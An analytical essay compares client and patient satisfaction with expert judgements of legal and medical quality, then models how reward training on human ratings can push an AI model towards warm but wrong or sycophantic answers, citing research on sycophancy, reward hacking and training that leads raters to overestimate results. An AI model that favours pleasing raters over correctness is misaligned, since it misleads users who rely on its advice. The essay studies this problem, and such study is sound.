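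Two assessors, a solicitor and a specialist will-writer, judged each will. They did not know who had drafted it, according to the Law Society Gazette. If they disagreed about whether it should pass, three more assessors judged it and the majority decided. Of the 101 wills assessed in time, 26 failed. The assessors found that 24 did not meet the client's needs well enough and eight were not legally valid. Six failed on both counts. Do-it-yourself wills did worst, with 11 of 26 failing, but 15 of the other 75 also failed, including nine of the 41 bought from solicitors.

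Many of the faults concerned things the client might never have thought about. Some wills didn't cover what would happen if a beneficiary died before the client. Others left no instructions for whatever remained after the specific gifts, so the law would decide who received it. One left all the shares in a company to a 13-year-old son. One client wanted everything to go straight to her child, but her will put the estate into a trust with several possible beneficiaries.

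IFF Research measured satisfaction mainly through a separate online survey of 500 people who had bought a will in the previous year, 79% of whom rated its quality 8 or more out of 10. The failure rate of about a quarter comes from a different group, IFF Research's 102 shoppers. IFF Research says satisfaction among the shoppers followed a similar pattern, but gives no percentage and does not report whether those with failed wills were less satisfied. If 79% of the shoppers were also satisfied, at least five of the 26 failed wills belonged to satisfied buyers, and possibly all of them did.

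| How people made the will | Survey: rated quality 8 or more | Assessment: wills that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | 84% of 259 | 9 of 41 |
| Specialist will-writer | 77% of 116 | 5 of 24 |
| Online, by themselves | 79% of 42 | 8 of 18 |
| On paper, by themselves | 67% of 78 | 3 of 8 |

People who had made their will online were about as satisfied as those who had used a will-writing company, but the experts failed almost half of the online wills. Buyers and experts agreed more closely about solicitors' wills, which did relatively well on both measures, and paper packs, which did relatively badly. The numbers are small, and one more failure would have raised the failure rate for paper wills from three in eight to half. The groups also differ slightly, because the survey figures are grouped by who wrote the will and the assessments by where the person bought it.

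The shoppers' comments suggest what they were rating. One man was pleased that his online will looked professional, with "fancy scroll work and fonts". When asked about her will-writer's professionalism, one woman complained that "he didn't have a tie". A solicitor's client thought two pages was not a lot for the money, whereas the assessors often criticised wills for being needlessly complicated.

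But clients noticed real errors too. One man found that his will contained nothing from his instructions except the names, and another reported mistakes in his donations. A woman with stepchildren in the family objected that her solicitor had assumed from the start that everything would go to the other spouse. People can check whether a will matches their instructions much more easily than whether they should have asked for something else. In the survey, 86% of buyers felt they fully understood their will when they received it.

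### Whether the experts were too strict

A defender of the advisers could argue that the experts' standards were too high. Specialists may mark down advice that would have served the client well enough, in which case the clients were right to be satisfied and missed little.

Moorhead and Sherr partly accept this, because their reviewers were specialists grading people who worked in other fields. But the reviewers were also lenient. They did not grade vague advice as substandard if the adviser misled nobody and invited the client to come back. One reviewer described some debt advice as sketchy and partly incorrect, but too cursory to have done the client much harm. The reviewers also graded the plan of action separately from the accuracy of the advice, so dismissing the "inadequate" grades as pedantry would still leave the 20 damaging plans unexplained.

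However, the reviewers could only predict harm, because the test clients were not really at risk of losing a flat. The reviewers also relied on the test clients' written accounts, so an adviser would have looked worse if a test client forgot to write down correct advice. Moorhead and Sherr don't report whether a second reviewer would have given the same grades.

In the will study, the pass mark was "Passable", the middle of five grades, so a will could pass without being good. The assessors also passed unsigned drafts without testing whether the client would sign them correctly in front of witnesses, so they may have missed some invalid wills. But the method could also be unfair to the person who wrote the will, because the assessors compared it with a questionnaire that the client filled in after buying it. A solicitor can hardly be blamed for leaving out a wish that the client first mentioned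 in the questionnaire.

The first two assessors must have disagreed about roughly a third of the 101 wills, since disputed wills received five ratings, undisputed ones received two, and there were 301 ratings in total. The Law Society Gazette reported that more than one in three wills were "poor" or "very poor". This seems to be based on ratings rather than wills, since 103 of the 301 ratings were that low. Disputed wills count more heavily in that total because they have more ratings, so the failure rate of about one in four is the safer figure.

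Some of the faults were minor, such as missing clause numbers or old-fashioned wording, and IFF Research accepts that a will that failed the assessment might do little harm. Other faults didn't depend on how strict the assessor was. One will left a gift to a trust that did not exist, and in others a beneficiary had acted as a witness and so, in England, would normally lose the gift. In the *Solicitors Journal* article *Catching up*, Bunker agreed that too many of the wills contained basic errors and warned the profession against complacency. A more lenient panel would have failed fewer wills, but it would still have had to fail some whose owners had no reason to doubt them.

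## Where client ratings, expert review and case results agree

In a large English study, advisers with happier clients also did better work in the experts' opinion and won more for the people they advised. This suggests that client ratings have some connection to legal competence, even though in much smaller studies, test clients and people buying wills were often content with work that experts failed.

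### The legal aid contracting pilot

For decades, legal aid in England and Wales paid only for advice from solicitors' firms and from law centres that employed lawyers. In the 1990s the Legal Aid Board, which later became the Legal Services Commission, began to fund non-profit advice agencies whose staff were almost all non-lawyers. Solicitors complained of "justice on the cheap". From 1997 to 1999 the Board piloted new contracts with both kinds of provider. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) used the pilot to test whether lawyers did better work than non-lawyers.

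The pilot involved 143 organisations, of which 43 were non-lawyer agencies and nearly all the rest were private firms. The study covered civil problems other than family disputes, especially welfare benefits, debt, housing and employment. It included cases that went to a tribunal but not court litigation.

When each case closed, the adviser recorded what the client had gained on a form, which provided results for 82,705 cases. Seven solicitors, chosen from 170 applicants, graded a random selection of closed files on a five-point scale from non-performance to excellence, with "threshold competence" in the middle. The analysis used 718 files. Moorhead and colleagues also posted a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and received 867 usable replies.

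| Measure | Non-lawyer agencies | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 76% | 70% |
| Clients who rated it poor or very poor | 8% | 13% |
| Files that experts graded excellent | 13% | 3% |
| Files graded above threshold competence, including excellent | 41% | 24% |
| Files graded below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Cases in which the client received a lump sum | 13% | 3% |
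| Cases in which the client gained a regular payment, such as a benefit | 12% | 2% |

The clients' preference for non-lawyers was modest. After Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the type of case, the client's age and whether the client had gained financially, the p-value was 0.064. If the two groups were equally popular, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a hundred, which is above the usual cutoff of five.

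Clients also answered ten more specific questions, and the non-lawyers did significantly better on eight of them, before any adjustment. The gap was widest on whether the adviser knew the right people to speak to, with 77% of the agencies' clients giving the top answer, compared with 61% of the solicitors'. That question was about as close as the questionnaire came to measuring legal competence, because Moorhead and colleagues deliberately asked only about matters that a client could reasonably judge, and not whether the advice was correct.

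The difference in results was much larger. Some of it arose because the two groups took on different work, but it remained in the areas where Moorhead and colleagues could compare similar cases. They estimated that a solicitor was about a quarter as likely as a non-lawyer agency to get a client money in a benefits case, and about half as likely in an employment case. They found no clear pattern in housing cases.

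### Test clients at the front desk

In one part of the pilot, however, experts had more concerns about the non-lawyer agencies than about the solicitors, although the difference was not statistically significant. Four test clients tried to visit 45 of the organisations, 12 of them non-lawyer agencies, and the experts later used the clients' written accounts to assess the advice.

Moorhead and colleagues thought the visits and the closed files had probably covered different advisers. A newcomer to an agency typically saw a volunteer, whose work the contract did not pay for, while the closed files mostly contained the work of paid specialists. The volunteers tended to give poor advice when they should have looked up the problem or passed the client to a specialist.

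The test clients had difficulty reaching a volunteer at five of the 12 agencies, some of which closed when they were busy or made people queue for long periods. Real clients might have given up, and those who did would never have received a satisfaction survey about the casework. The agencies' good ratings therefore come from people who managed to see a volunteer.

### How far to trust the agreement

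Clients, experts and case results all favoured the non-lawyers, but each measure has a weakness. Only 28% of clients replied to the survey (26% of the agencies' clients and 33% of the solicitors'). The agencies led by six percentage points overall in the clients' ratings, so a slight difference in who replied could have created that lead or hidden a larger one.

The expert reviewers worked from complete files at the organisation's premises, so they knew whether they were grading a solicitor or a non-lawyer. It's hard to say which way this would have swayed them, because all seven were solicitors, but Moorhead and colleagues had looked for people with experience of both private practice and non-profit work. The advisers reported their own case results.

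The three measures are also not fully independent, because the expert grades and the client ratings were both related to whether the client had gained financially. A client who receives £2,000 is likely to be pleased. A reviewer who sees the payment in the file may think better of the letters that preceded it, even if the other side would have paid anyway. Or the letters may have been good and won the money. The comparison between solicitors and non-lawyers doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the experts still preferred the non-lawyers' files after Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for financial results.

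Before adjustment, though, a quarter of the files in each group fell below threshold competence. After adjustment, the odds of falling below it were about five or six times as high for solicitors as for non-lawyers, depending on how the Board paid the solicitors. That gap depends heavily on the adjustments, so the simpler finding that non-lawyers produced more of the very good files seems safer.

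One file in four was substandard for both agencies and solicitors, but only 8% of the agencies' clients and 13% of the solicitors' clients called the service poor or very poor. The files and the survey replies come from different samples, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how many satisfied clients got bad advice. But if the samples were at all alike, many people whose files failed must have rated the service at least "fair".

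Despite this agreement, Moorhead and colleagues wrote that clients' views "tell us very little about the key issues for quality", among which they counted correct advice. They also worried that unrestrained competition would lead providers to cut the quality that clients can't see and protect what they can see, above all the price. The pilot gave this worry some support. The Board had randomly assigned the solicitors' firms to three payment methods, and the worst work came from the firms that received a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases, the method closest to competitive tendering.

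### The companion paper

The same team published *What clients know* (2003), on client perspectives and legal competence, in the *International Journal of the Legal Profession*. *He did everything he possibly could for me…* (Melville, Stephen and colleagues, 2012) cites what appears to be this paper for the finding that clients are very satisfied with matters such as communication but feel less able to comment on legal competence.

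They also quote a passage about a puzzle in the research. Many academics had described lawyers as remote from their clients and inclined to serve their own interests, yet clients seldom see their own lawyers that way. The passage suggests that the academics may have been wrong, or that some clients don't know what to expect and are grateful for any sign of interest. It also says that a lawyer is unlikely to be able to stay disengaged while appearing to care.

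Melville and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had brought medical negligence claims through one specialist firm in northern England, and compared their accounts with the firm's files. They concluded that lawyers are very good at deflecting a client's dissatisfaction onto other people involved in the claim. The files contradicted some of the claimants' memories. Most claimants said they had found the firm through friends or family or by searching online, but according to the files, other solicitors had referred nine of them for a fee.

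The interviews can't show how often lawyers manage their image successfully, because the firm helped choose the interviewees and was reluctant to let the researchers contact some of its unhappier clients. But they do suggest one way a lawyer could do poor work and still get good ratings, even over a long case in which the client gets to know the lawyer well.

### How averages can agree when single ratings don't help

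The pilot compared two groups of organisations but did not match each client's rating with an expert's grade for that client's file. Group averages can agree closely even when a single client's rating is almost useless for judging the advice that client received, as in this invented example of two agencies with 100 clients each.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, satisfied client | 72 | 42 |
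| Correct advice, dissatisfied client | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong advice, satisfied client | 18 | 28 |
| Wrong advice, dissatisfied client | 2 | 12 |

Agency A gives correct advice to 80 clients and satisfies 90, while Agency B gives correct advice to 60 and satisfies 70. Anyone choosing between them by average satisfaction would pick the more competent agency.

But the clients in this example can't recognise correct advice at all. At Agency A, 90% of clients are satisfied, whether their advice was correct or wrong. At Agency B, 70% are satisfied in either case. Across both agencies, 70% of all clients and 71% of satisfied clients received correct advice, so learning that a client was satisfied raises the probability that their advice was correct by one percentage point.

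The averages agree because something else makes Agency A better at both jobs. It might have more time for each client, more experienced staff, or a manager who insists on proper notes and prompt replies. Time is an obvious candidate in the pilot, because the Board paid non-lawyer agencies for 1,100 hours of work per caseworker each year, and they typically spent at least two and a half hours longer on a case than solicitors did. An adviser with more time can listen for longer and look up the rule. But time can't be the whole explanation, since the non-lawyers' files and results were still better after Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for it. The researchers thought specialisation was probably important.

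Averages might also agree because clients notice good work slightly, and the effect shows up once enough ratings are combined. The pilot's figures allow a rough check. Non-lawyers had 17 percentage points more files above threshold competence and six points more clients who gave one of the top two ratings. For better work alone to produce those six points, clients with above-threshold files would have to be about 35 points more likely than other clients to give a high rating. That is possible, but it would mean clients were surprisingly good at judging legal quality. It seems more likely that much of the gap came from things clients can see, like being listened to.

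Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. A legal aid funder deciding which agency to keep could use average satisfaction, at least as a first indication. Dana's good impression of her adviser is no help in working out whether she really has six months to file. When a rater compares two answers from the same AI model, the situation resembles that within a single agency. Both answers share whatever makes the model good in general, so the rater favours the correct one only if they can tell which it is, or if it also happens to be more appealing.

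### Patients' ratings and their medical records

Medicine offers a larger test, because hospitals and clinics survey their patients and keep records that researchers can check against accepted standards. Some medical studies also compare each patient's rating with the care that patient received, which the legal aid pilot did not do.

In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) studied 236 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health and belonged to one of two American managed-care plans. The researchers used medical records and some interviews to check 13 months of each patient's care against 207 indicators, each setting out what a doctor should do for a patient with one of 22 conditions. The patients then rated their care overall and answered questions about how well their doctors and nurses communicated.

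Patients gave an average rating of about 9 out of 10, according to RAND (2006), which led the study with two partners, but they had received only 55% of the recommended care. Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings. The study did not detect higher ratings from patients who received better technical care.

The comparison somewhat favoured communication, because the same patient supplied both the overall rating and the answers about communication, and a halo effect could have raised both, as in Hill's survey. The technical quality scores came mainly from someone else's reading of the records, and each patient's score must have been rather imprecise, since nobody has all 22 conditions. Even so, a rating of 9 for care that left out almost half of what it should have included resembles the satisfaction of the people who bought defective wills, since a patient can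 hardly notice the absence of a test that no one mentioned.

Rao, Clarke and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care compared with objective records*, reached a similar conclusion using practice averages. They surveyed 3,487 patients aged 65 or over at 18 general practices in south-east England and compared each practice's average score for technical quality with its records. Because the patients rated technical quality specifically, the study is a medical counterpart to Hill's question about legal competence. Practices' average scores had a correlation of 0.22 with how well they monitored high blood pressure, 0.30 with how well they controlled it, and -0.05 with how many patients had a flu vaccination.

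None of the three correlations was statistically significant, but the study compared only 18 practices, despite having thousands of patients, so it could easily have missed a real link. The 95% confidence interval for blood pressure control ran from -0.19 to 0.67, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship or with none.

*The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010) did find a link in a much larger sample of 927 American hospitals. Patients' overall ratings and their willingness to recommend the hospital correlated with its technical performance at between 0.15 and 0.63, depending on the condition. As with the two invented agencies, this link could exist even if patients can't judge their own treatment, because a well-run hospital may have both polite nurses and reliable procedures.

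### What the reviews found

Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety*, covered 55 studies and took a much more favourable view of patients' ratings than Chang's team had. They counted 429 positive links between patients' experience and the safety or effectiveness of their care, 127 cases in which researchers had looked for a link and found none, and very few in which better experience went with worse care.

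Those totals cover far more than technical quality. Some of the links are with patients' own reports of their health, so the same person again supplies both answers. Many others are with whether patients take their medicine or turn up for screening, where the evidence was especially strong. One analysis found that good communication went with following the treatment in 125 of 127 studies, and that patients' odds of following it were 1.62 times as high when their doctor had been trained in communication.

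This is a real benefit of a good manner, and lawyers presumably have an equivalent, since a client who trusts a lawyer may be more willing to bring in an embarrassing letter. But it doesn't require the patient to know whether the prescription was right, so a patient who likes the doctor will take the wrong tablets as faithfully as the right ones.

Doyle and colleagues called the evidence on technical quality mixed. Several studies found a positive link between patients' ratings and recommended care, but two that relied on medical records found none. Patients' ability to spot mistakes was equally uncertain. In two studies, their accounts of harm in hospital tended to match the records, but in another, medical reviewers judged only 2% of the errors patients reported to be real clinical errors. They attributed most of the rest to misunderstandings or to problems of behaviour and communication.

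King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the newest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, which covers 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023. Seven studies found that better experience consistently went with better safety, six found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that patients had a better experience where care was less safe. King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because the results were inconsistent. They work for a charity that sells patient surveys, which perhaps makes their caution more persuasive.

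All six studies that found no link used only overall measures of experience. King and colleagues suggest that specific questions, such as whether staff explained the medicines, may detect safety problems better than a general score. The idea is reasonable, but five of the seven consistently positive studies also used only overall measures, so the choice of question can't be the main reason the results differ.

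### Why the medical studies disagree

A better explanation is that the studies counted different things as good care, only some of which patients can see. Patients who fall on the ward or pick up an infection know about it and will probably think less of the hospital. In one study that King and colleagues reviewed, patients who had suffered at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. Chang's indicators, by contrast, included many steps that would cause no immediate discomfort if omitted.

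Abdalla, Pavlova and Groot (2023) found the same division in *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care*, which followed 17 Saudi hospitals over 13 quarters. Hospitals with better patient ratings tended to have fewer infections, fewer readmissions and shorter stays, with correlations between about -0.3 and -0.4. Ratings had no significant link with deaths, and patients who die don't fill in the survey. Abdalla and colleagues concluded that patients' ratings complement measures of clinical quality but can't replace them. The correlations treat repeated readings from the same 17 hospitals as independent, so they look more precise than they are.

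Patients' reports of how they are doing may be more informative about the quality of their care than their satisfaction. The study *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patients' answers with an audit of the mental health trusts that treated them. Patients' ratings of their own outcome had a statistically significant correlation of 0.33 with a trust's overall audit score. The correlation for satisfaction was 0.21 and was not statistically significant.

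The audit's separate parts fit the idea that people rate what they can see. Satisfaction was significantly related only to care planning, and a patient can easily tell whether anyone has drawn up a plan. The quality of drug treatment had a correlation of only 0.11 with satisfaction, compared with 0.31 with patients' ratings of their outcome. With so many comparisons, one or two might be significant by chance. The pattern would still make sense, because patients can't easily judge a prescription but can often tell whether the voices they hear have become quieter.

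Legal clients can rarely use the result in this way, as the defective wills showed. When the result comes quickly and depends heavily on the adviser's work, as in some benefits claims, asking clients what they received may be more useful than asking how satisfied they were.

Clients can also like an organisation whose technical quality is poor. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* reports that in Ghana, clients' opinions of a clinic correlated slightly negatively with its technical quality (-0.10), while the opinions of the clinic's own staff correlated positively (0.46). Staff may know whether the equipment works and whether their colleagues follow the guidelines, which patients are unlikely to find out.

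## How a reward learned from ratings can favour manner over correctness

Clients' ratings are a poor guide to whether a particular piece of advice was right, but an AI model trained on ratings will not necessarily give bad advice. Whether it does depends on how often raters notice errors, how much they like a good manner, and how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. The argument below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the problem might arise, but only experiments can show how often it does.

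### Two answers to Dana's question

Suppose Dana asks an AI model how long she has to file her claim. Answer A gives the correct limit of three months in two curt sentences. Answer B sympathises with her, explains the procedure clearly and tells her she has six months.

Say that A scores 0 in a rater's mind. B's warmth adds 1 point, but a rater who notices the error takes off 3, which leaves B on -2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, B wins 1/(1 + e^-1), or about 73%, of comparisons in which the rater misses the error, and 1/(1 + e^2), or about 12%, of those in which the rater notices it. If raters notice with probability q, then overall:

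P(B wins) = q/(1 + e^2) + (1 - q)/(1 + e^-1)

| Chance that a rater notices the error (q) | B wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.38 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 12% |

These raters care three times as much about the error as about the warmth, yet B wins most comparisons if fewer than about 38% of them notice the error.

A larger penalty from raters who notice the error barely helps. If they deduct 10 points instead of 3, B still wins 58% of comparisons at q = 0.2. Even with an unlimited penalty, B would win more than half until about 32% of raters noticed the error. The one rater in five who knows the time limit may be appalled by B, but the comparison data include only which answer she picked.

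Scores would preserve the strength of her opinion. If raters marked each answer and the developer averaged the marks, B would average 1 - (0.2 × 10) = -1, and A would win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this difference holds more generally. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the rater spotted the error. Standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, whereas a model fitted to numerical scores learns the average score. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme opinions. That is useful when a few raters have unusual tastes, but in Dana's case it reduces the influence of the raters who know the law.

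### Why more ratings do not help

These raters prefer B, but with only ten ratings, A would still get more votes than B about 15% of the time by luck. That would almost never happen with a thousand ratings, because more ratings of the same kind give a more precise estimate of what raters prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data in their proof, as do Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The latter paper traces a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes to bias in the raters' choices. A small sample can add random errors, but the bias remains even with unlimited data.

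The problem may also affect only some questions. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses feedback that is wrong on a subset of hard cases. In its analysis, the difficulty depends on how common those cases are, how biased the feedback on them is, and how much is at stake in getting them wrong. Questions about deadlines might be a small share of all legal questions, but a mistake about a deadline can lose the client the whole claim.

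### How training magnifies a small preference

If B wins 61% of comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.44, between the two scores. The standard training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point, leaving it less freedom to pursue reward.

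This objective has an exact solution, which *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two answers, this becomes:

new odds of B = starting odds of B × exp(gap/β)

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B by a little over 80, and B becomes about 99% of the answers.

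| β | Share of answers that are B after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

At β = 1 the model would merely reproduce the raters' own split. A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Training also magnifies a preference for correct answers. If half the raters noticed the error (q = 0.5), B would win only 43% of comparisons, and training with β = 0.1 would cut it to about 5% of answers. The trained model would then be right almost every time, instead of wrong almost every time as it is when only a fifth of raters notice.

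The result also depends on how often the starting model gives B. If B made up 1% of its answers, the same training at q = 0.2 would raise that share to roughly 45%, but if B made up 0.01%, its share would stay below 1%. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that the amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident of its answer regardless of what the user believes.

Real training only approximates the exact solution. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the limits on each update in PPO, a common training algorithm, do not by themselves guarantee that solution. A developer may also stop early, so the model changes less. Some recent methods for training on automatically checked tasks drop the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that, in the ideal case, this gives all the probability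 to the highest-scoring answer. That is fine when the score comes from a reliable check, but with ratings, a 51% preference for B would make the model choose B every time.

A developer can strongly favour higher-scoring answers without further training, by drawing several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. If answers A and B are equally likely and B scores even slightly higher, drawing seven answers means the user sees B about 99% of the time, because A is shown only when all seven draws are A.

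### Why a market selects less sharply

The same preference has a weaker effect in a market for lawyers. If 61% of clients prefer a warm adviser to a blunt one, the warm adviser gets about 61% of the clients and the blunt one gets the rest. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares the penalty weight to the scale parameter in the logit models that economists use to describe such choices. A small value concentrates the choices on one option. This market corresponds to a penalty weight of β = 1.

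Selection among real lawyers is probably weaker still, because few clients compare providers, price and location also affect their choice, and a popular adviser can see only a limited number of people. A comparison site that always listed the top-rated adviser first would strengthen the selection, but blunt advisers would still have some clients. A single trained model, by contrast, may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks.

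### When manner and correctness conflict

Suppose the model can also produce a third answer, C, which is as warm as B and as correct as A. At q = 0.2, C wins 59% of comparisons with B and 73% with A, so training would favour C. Whether ratings favour less correct answers therefore depends on how manner and correctness are combined in the answers the model can produce.

Manner and correctness often improve together. An answer that asks Dana when her employment ended is more attentive and also more likely to give her the right date. Raters who reward attentiveness would then improve the model's accuracy even if they never noticed an error. Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, training on it cannot make the model's answers worse on average. The more closely manner tracks correctness, the closer a reward for manner comes to a reward for true quality.

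If manner and correctness are independent, the model is equally likely to give either deadline in either tone. Rewarding warmth then has no effect on correctness, which depends entirely on the raters who notice errors. At q = 0.2, these raters create a reward gap of 0.37 between a correct answer and an equally warm wrong one, and strong training could turn that into a large improvement. At q = 0.02, the gap is less than 0.04, and training even at β = 0.1 would raise correct answers only from 50% to about 59%. The ratings don't push the model towards errors, but they reward correctness only weakly when errors are hard to see.

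The ratings work against correctness only when the correct advice is unwelcome. Suppose Dana asks in the fifth month. The correct answer is that her claim is probably too late, which is bad news even when put kindly. If raters take off a point for the bad news, C drops from 1 to 0, while B still scores 1 with every rater who misses the error. The numbers are then the same as in the original example, and training at q = 0.2 leads the model to B. The effect may be weaker with paid raters, who may mind the news less than Dana would.

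Shapira and colleagues give one condition that covers all three possibilities. Training makes a trait, such as agreeing with the user's mistake, more common if, among the starting model's own answers, those with the trait have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than those without it. When training is weak, it is enough to check whether answers with the trait have a higher average reward.

They applied this check to public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. Answers that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On most questions, the reward favoured correcting the user.

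Averages are a less reliable guide when training is strong, because exp(reward/β) rises so steeply that a few wrong answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that reward errors among the best answers cause most of the harm. A model trained on such a reward can look acceptable while it stays near its starting point, then get much worse as it moves away. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), penalising that movement does not solve the problem if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are relatively common.

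### Paying for the part of the job that shows

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

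Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the bonus for the measured task should be. If the employer can measure that task precisely and cannot measure the other at all, their formula reduces to:

best bonus = B1 - B2 × C12/C22

B1 is the value of a little more work on the measured task, and B2 is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C12 is how much harder the unmeasured task gets when the worker does more of the measured one, and is negative if doing more of one task makes the other easier.

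Suppose manner is the measured task, with a value of 1, correctness is the unmeasured task, with a value of 2, and C22 is 1. If the tasks help each other (C12 = -0.5), the best bonus for manner is 2. If neither affects the other (C12 = 0), the best bonus is 1. If they compete (C12 = 0.5), it is 0, so the employer does best to pay a flat wage. A developer can get a similar effect by training less hard on ratings, with a larger β.

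In another of their examples, a contractor remodels a home, and the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. By contrast, courtesy is one of the things client ratings measure best.

The theory depends on the worker having limited time. A lawyer who spends an hour reassuring a client has an hour less to look up the rule, but an AI model can add a kind sentence with almost no effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI by assuming that a model divides a fixed amount of effort among aspects of quality. Each aspect has a true weight w and a weight r in the reward. If a share λ of the model's behaviour follows the reward and the rest follows the true goal, the model acts as if the weight were λr + (1 - λ)w.

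Suppose Dana gives accuracy and pleasantness a weight of 1 each, but the reward gives accuracy only 0.2 and pleasantness 1. With λ = 0.8, the model acts as if accuracy had a weight of 0.36 and pleasantness 1. If each aspect improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model devotes about 11% of its effort to accuracy instead of half.

Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable whenever the evaluation misses part of what matters. They compare the trained model with an ideal one, not with the model before training, so a model could become much more accurate during training and still fall short of the ideal. They also accept that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more coherent and more accurate.

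### Varying the assumptions

In the two-answer example, raters are equally likely to notice every error. Suppose instead that they notice 60% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. The average of 40% is just above the break-even point, so the ratings look safe. But B wins only 36% of comparisons when its error is obvious and 61% when it is subtle, so training removes the obvious errors and encourages the subtle ones. The remaining errors are the hardest to notice, so a value of q that a developer measured before training will be too optimistic afterwards.

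*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that when raters see only part of what an AI system did, training can favour behaviour that makes them overestimate the result. The model's own learning may add to the problem. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) compares a fluent false answer with a truthful but less fluent one, and assumes that the model in training cannot distinguish fluency from accuracy.

Raters can also see errors that aren't there. Suppose 40% notice B's mistake, 10% wrongly believe that A is mistaken and take 3 points off it, and the rest find nothing wrong with either. B then wins 51% of comparisons, compared with 49% without the false alarms. A widespread myth about the law could easily cause such false alarms, but raters who look up the rule would raise q, the share who notice B's mistake.

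The example also assumes that all raters are alike. If 20% were employment lawyers who always noticed the error and 80% were lay people who never did, B would still win 61% of comparisons, and the reward model would learn the same gap. The model could not learn that almost all the lawyers chose A unless the developer recorded who made each choice. Raters' tastes also differ, and those who find B's sympathy patronising would reduce its advantage.

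Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more strongly when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. If so, Dana would be a worse judge of the answer to her question than a stranger with the same knowledge of the law. The same person may also judge inconsistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state can bias their choices and that the reward model can learn this bias.

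The last assumption is that ratings are the only reward signal, which is often false in 2026. If an automatic deadline check took one point off B's reward, B's lead of 0.44 would become a deficit of 0.56, and training with β = 0.1 would reduce B to less than 1% of answers. Training thus magnifies a modest signal for correctness as much as a modest preference for warmth, but the signal helps only with errors that the check can detect. Developers can also reward correctness more broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI train models on realistic situations designed to develop truthfulness, risk awareness and other beneficial traits.

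When training combines several reward signals, comparing the rewards for two answers can't predict the overall direction of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors have a negligible effect and that others make true quality rise faster than a perfect reward would. For instance, if all the answers to a question are correct, a reward model that overrates warmth doesn't make them less accurate.

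### The value of manner

One could object that the example treats warmth as a distraction, even though a correct answer doesn't help Dana if she is too upset or confused to use it. The raters who prefer B may be judging something that matters.

Gans gives a formal argument that a less informative tool can serve people better than a more informative one if the more informative one takes so much effort to use that they ignore it. But his argument concerns tools that leave out detail, not tools that give a false deadline. He adds that a designer can often make a tool both informative and easy to use by presenting accurate information simply.

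Still, a developer may have to accept some loss of accuracy to get advice that people will use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong advice does. Here are two invented advisers with 1,000 clients each.

| | Blunt adviser | Warm adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who receive correct advice | 950 | 800 |
| Share of clients who act on the advice | 50% | 90% |
| Clients who act on correct advice | 475 | 720 |
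| Clients who act on wrong advice | 25 | 180 |

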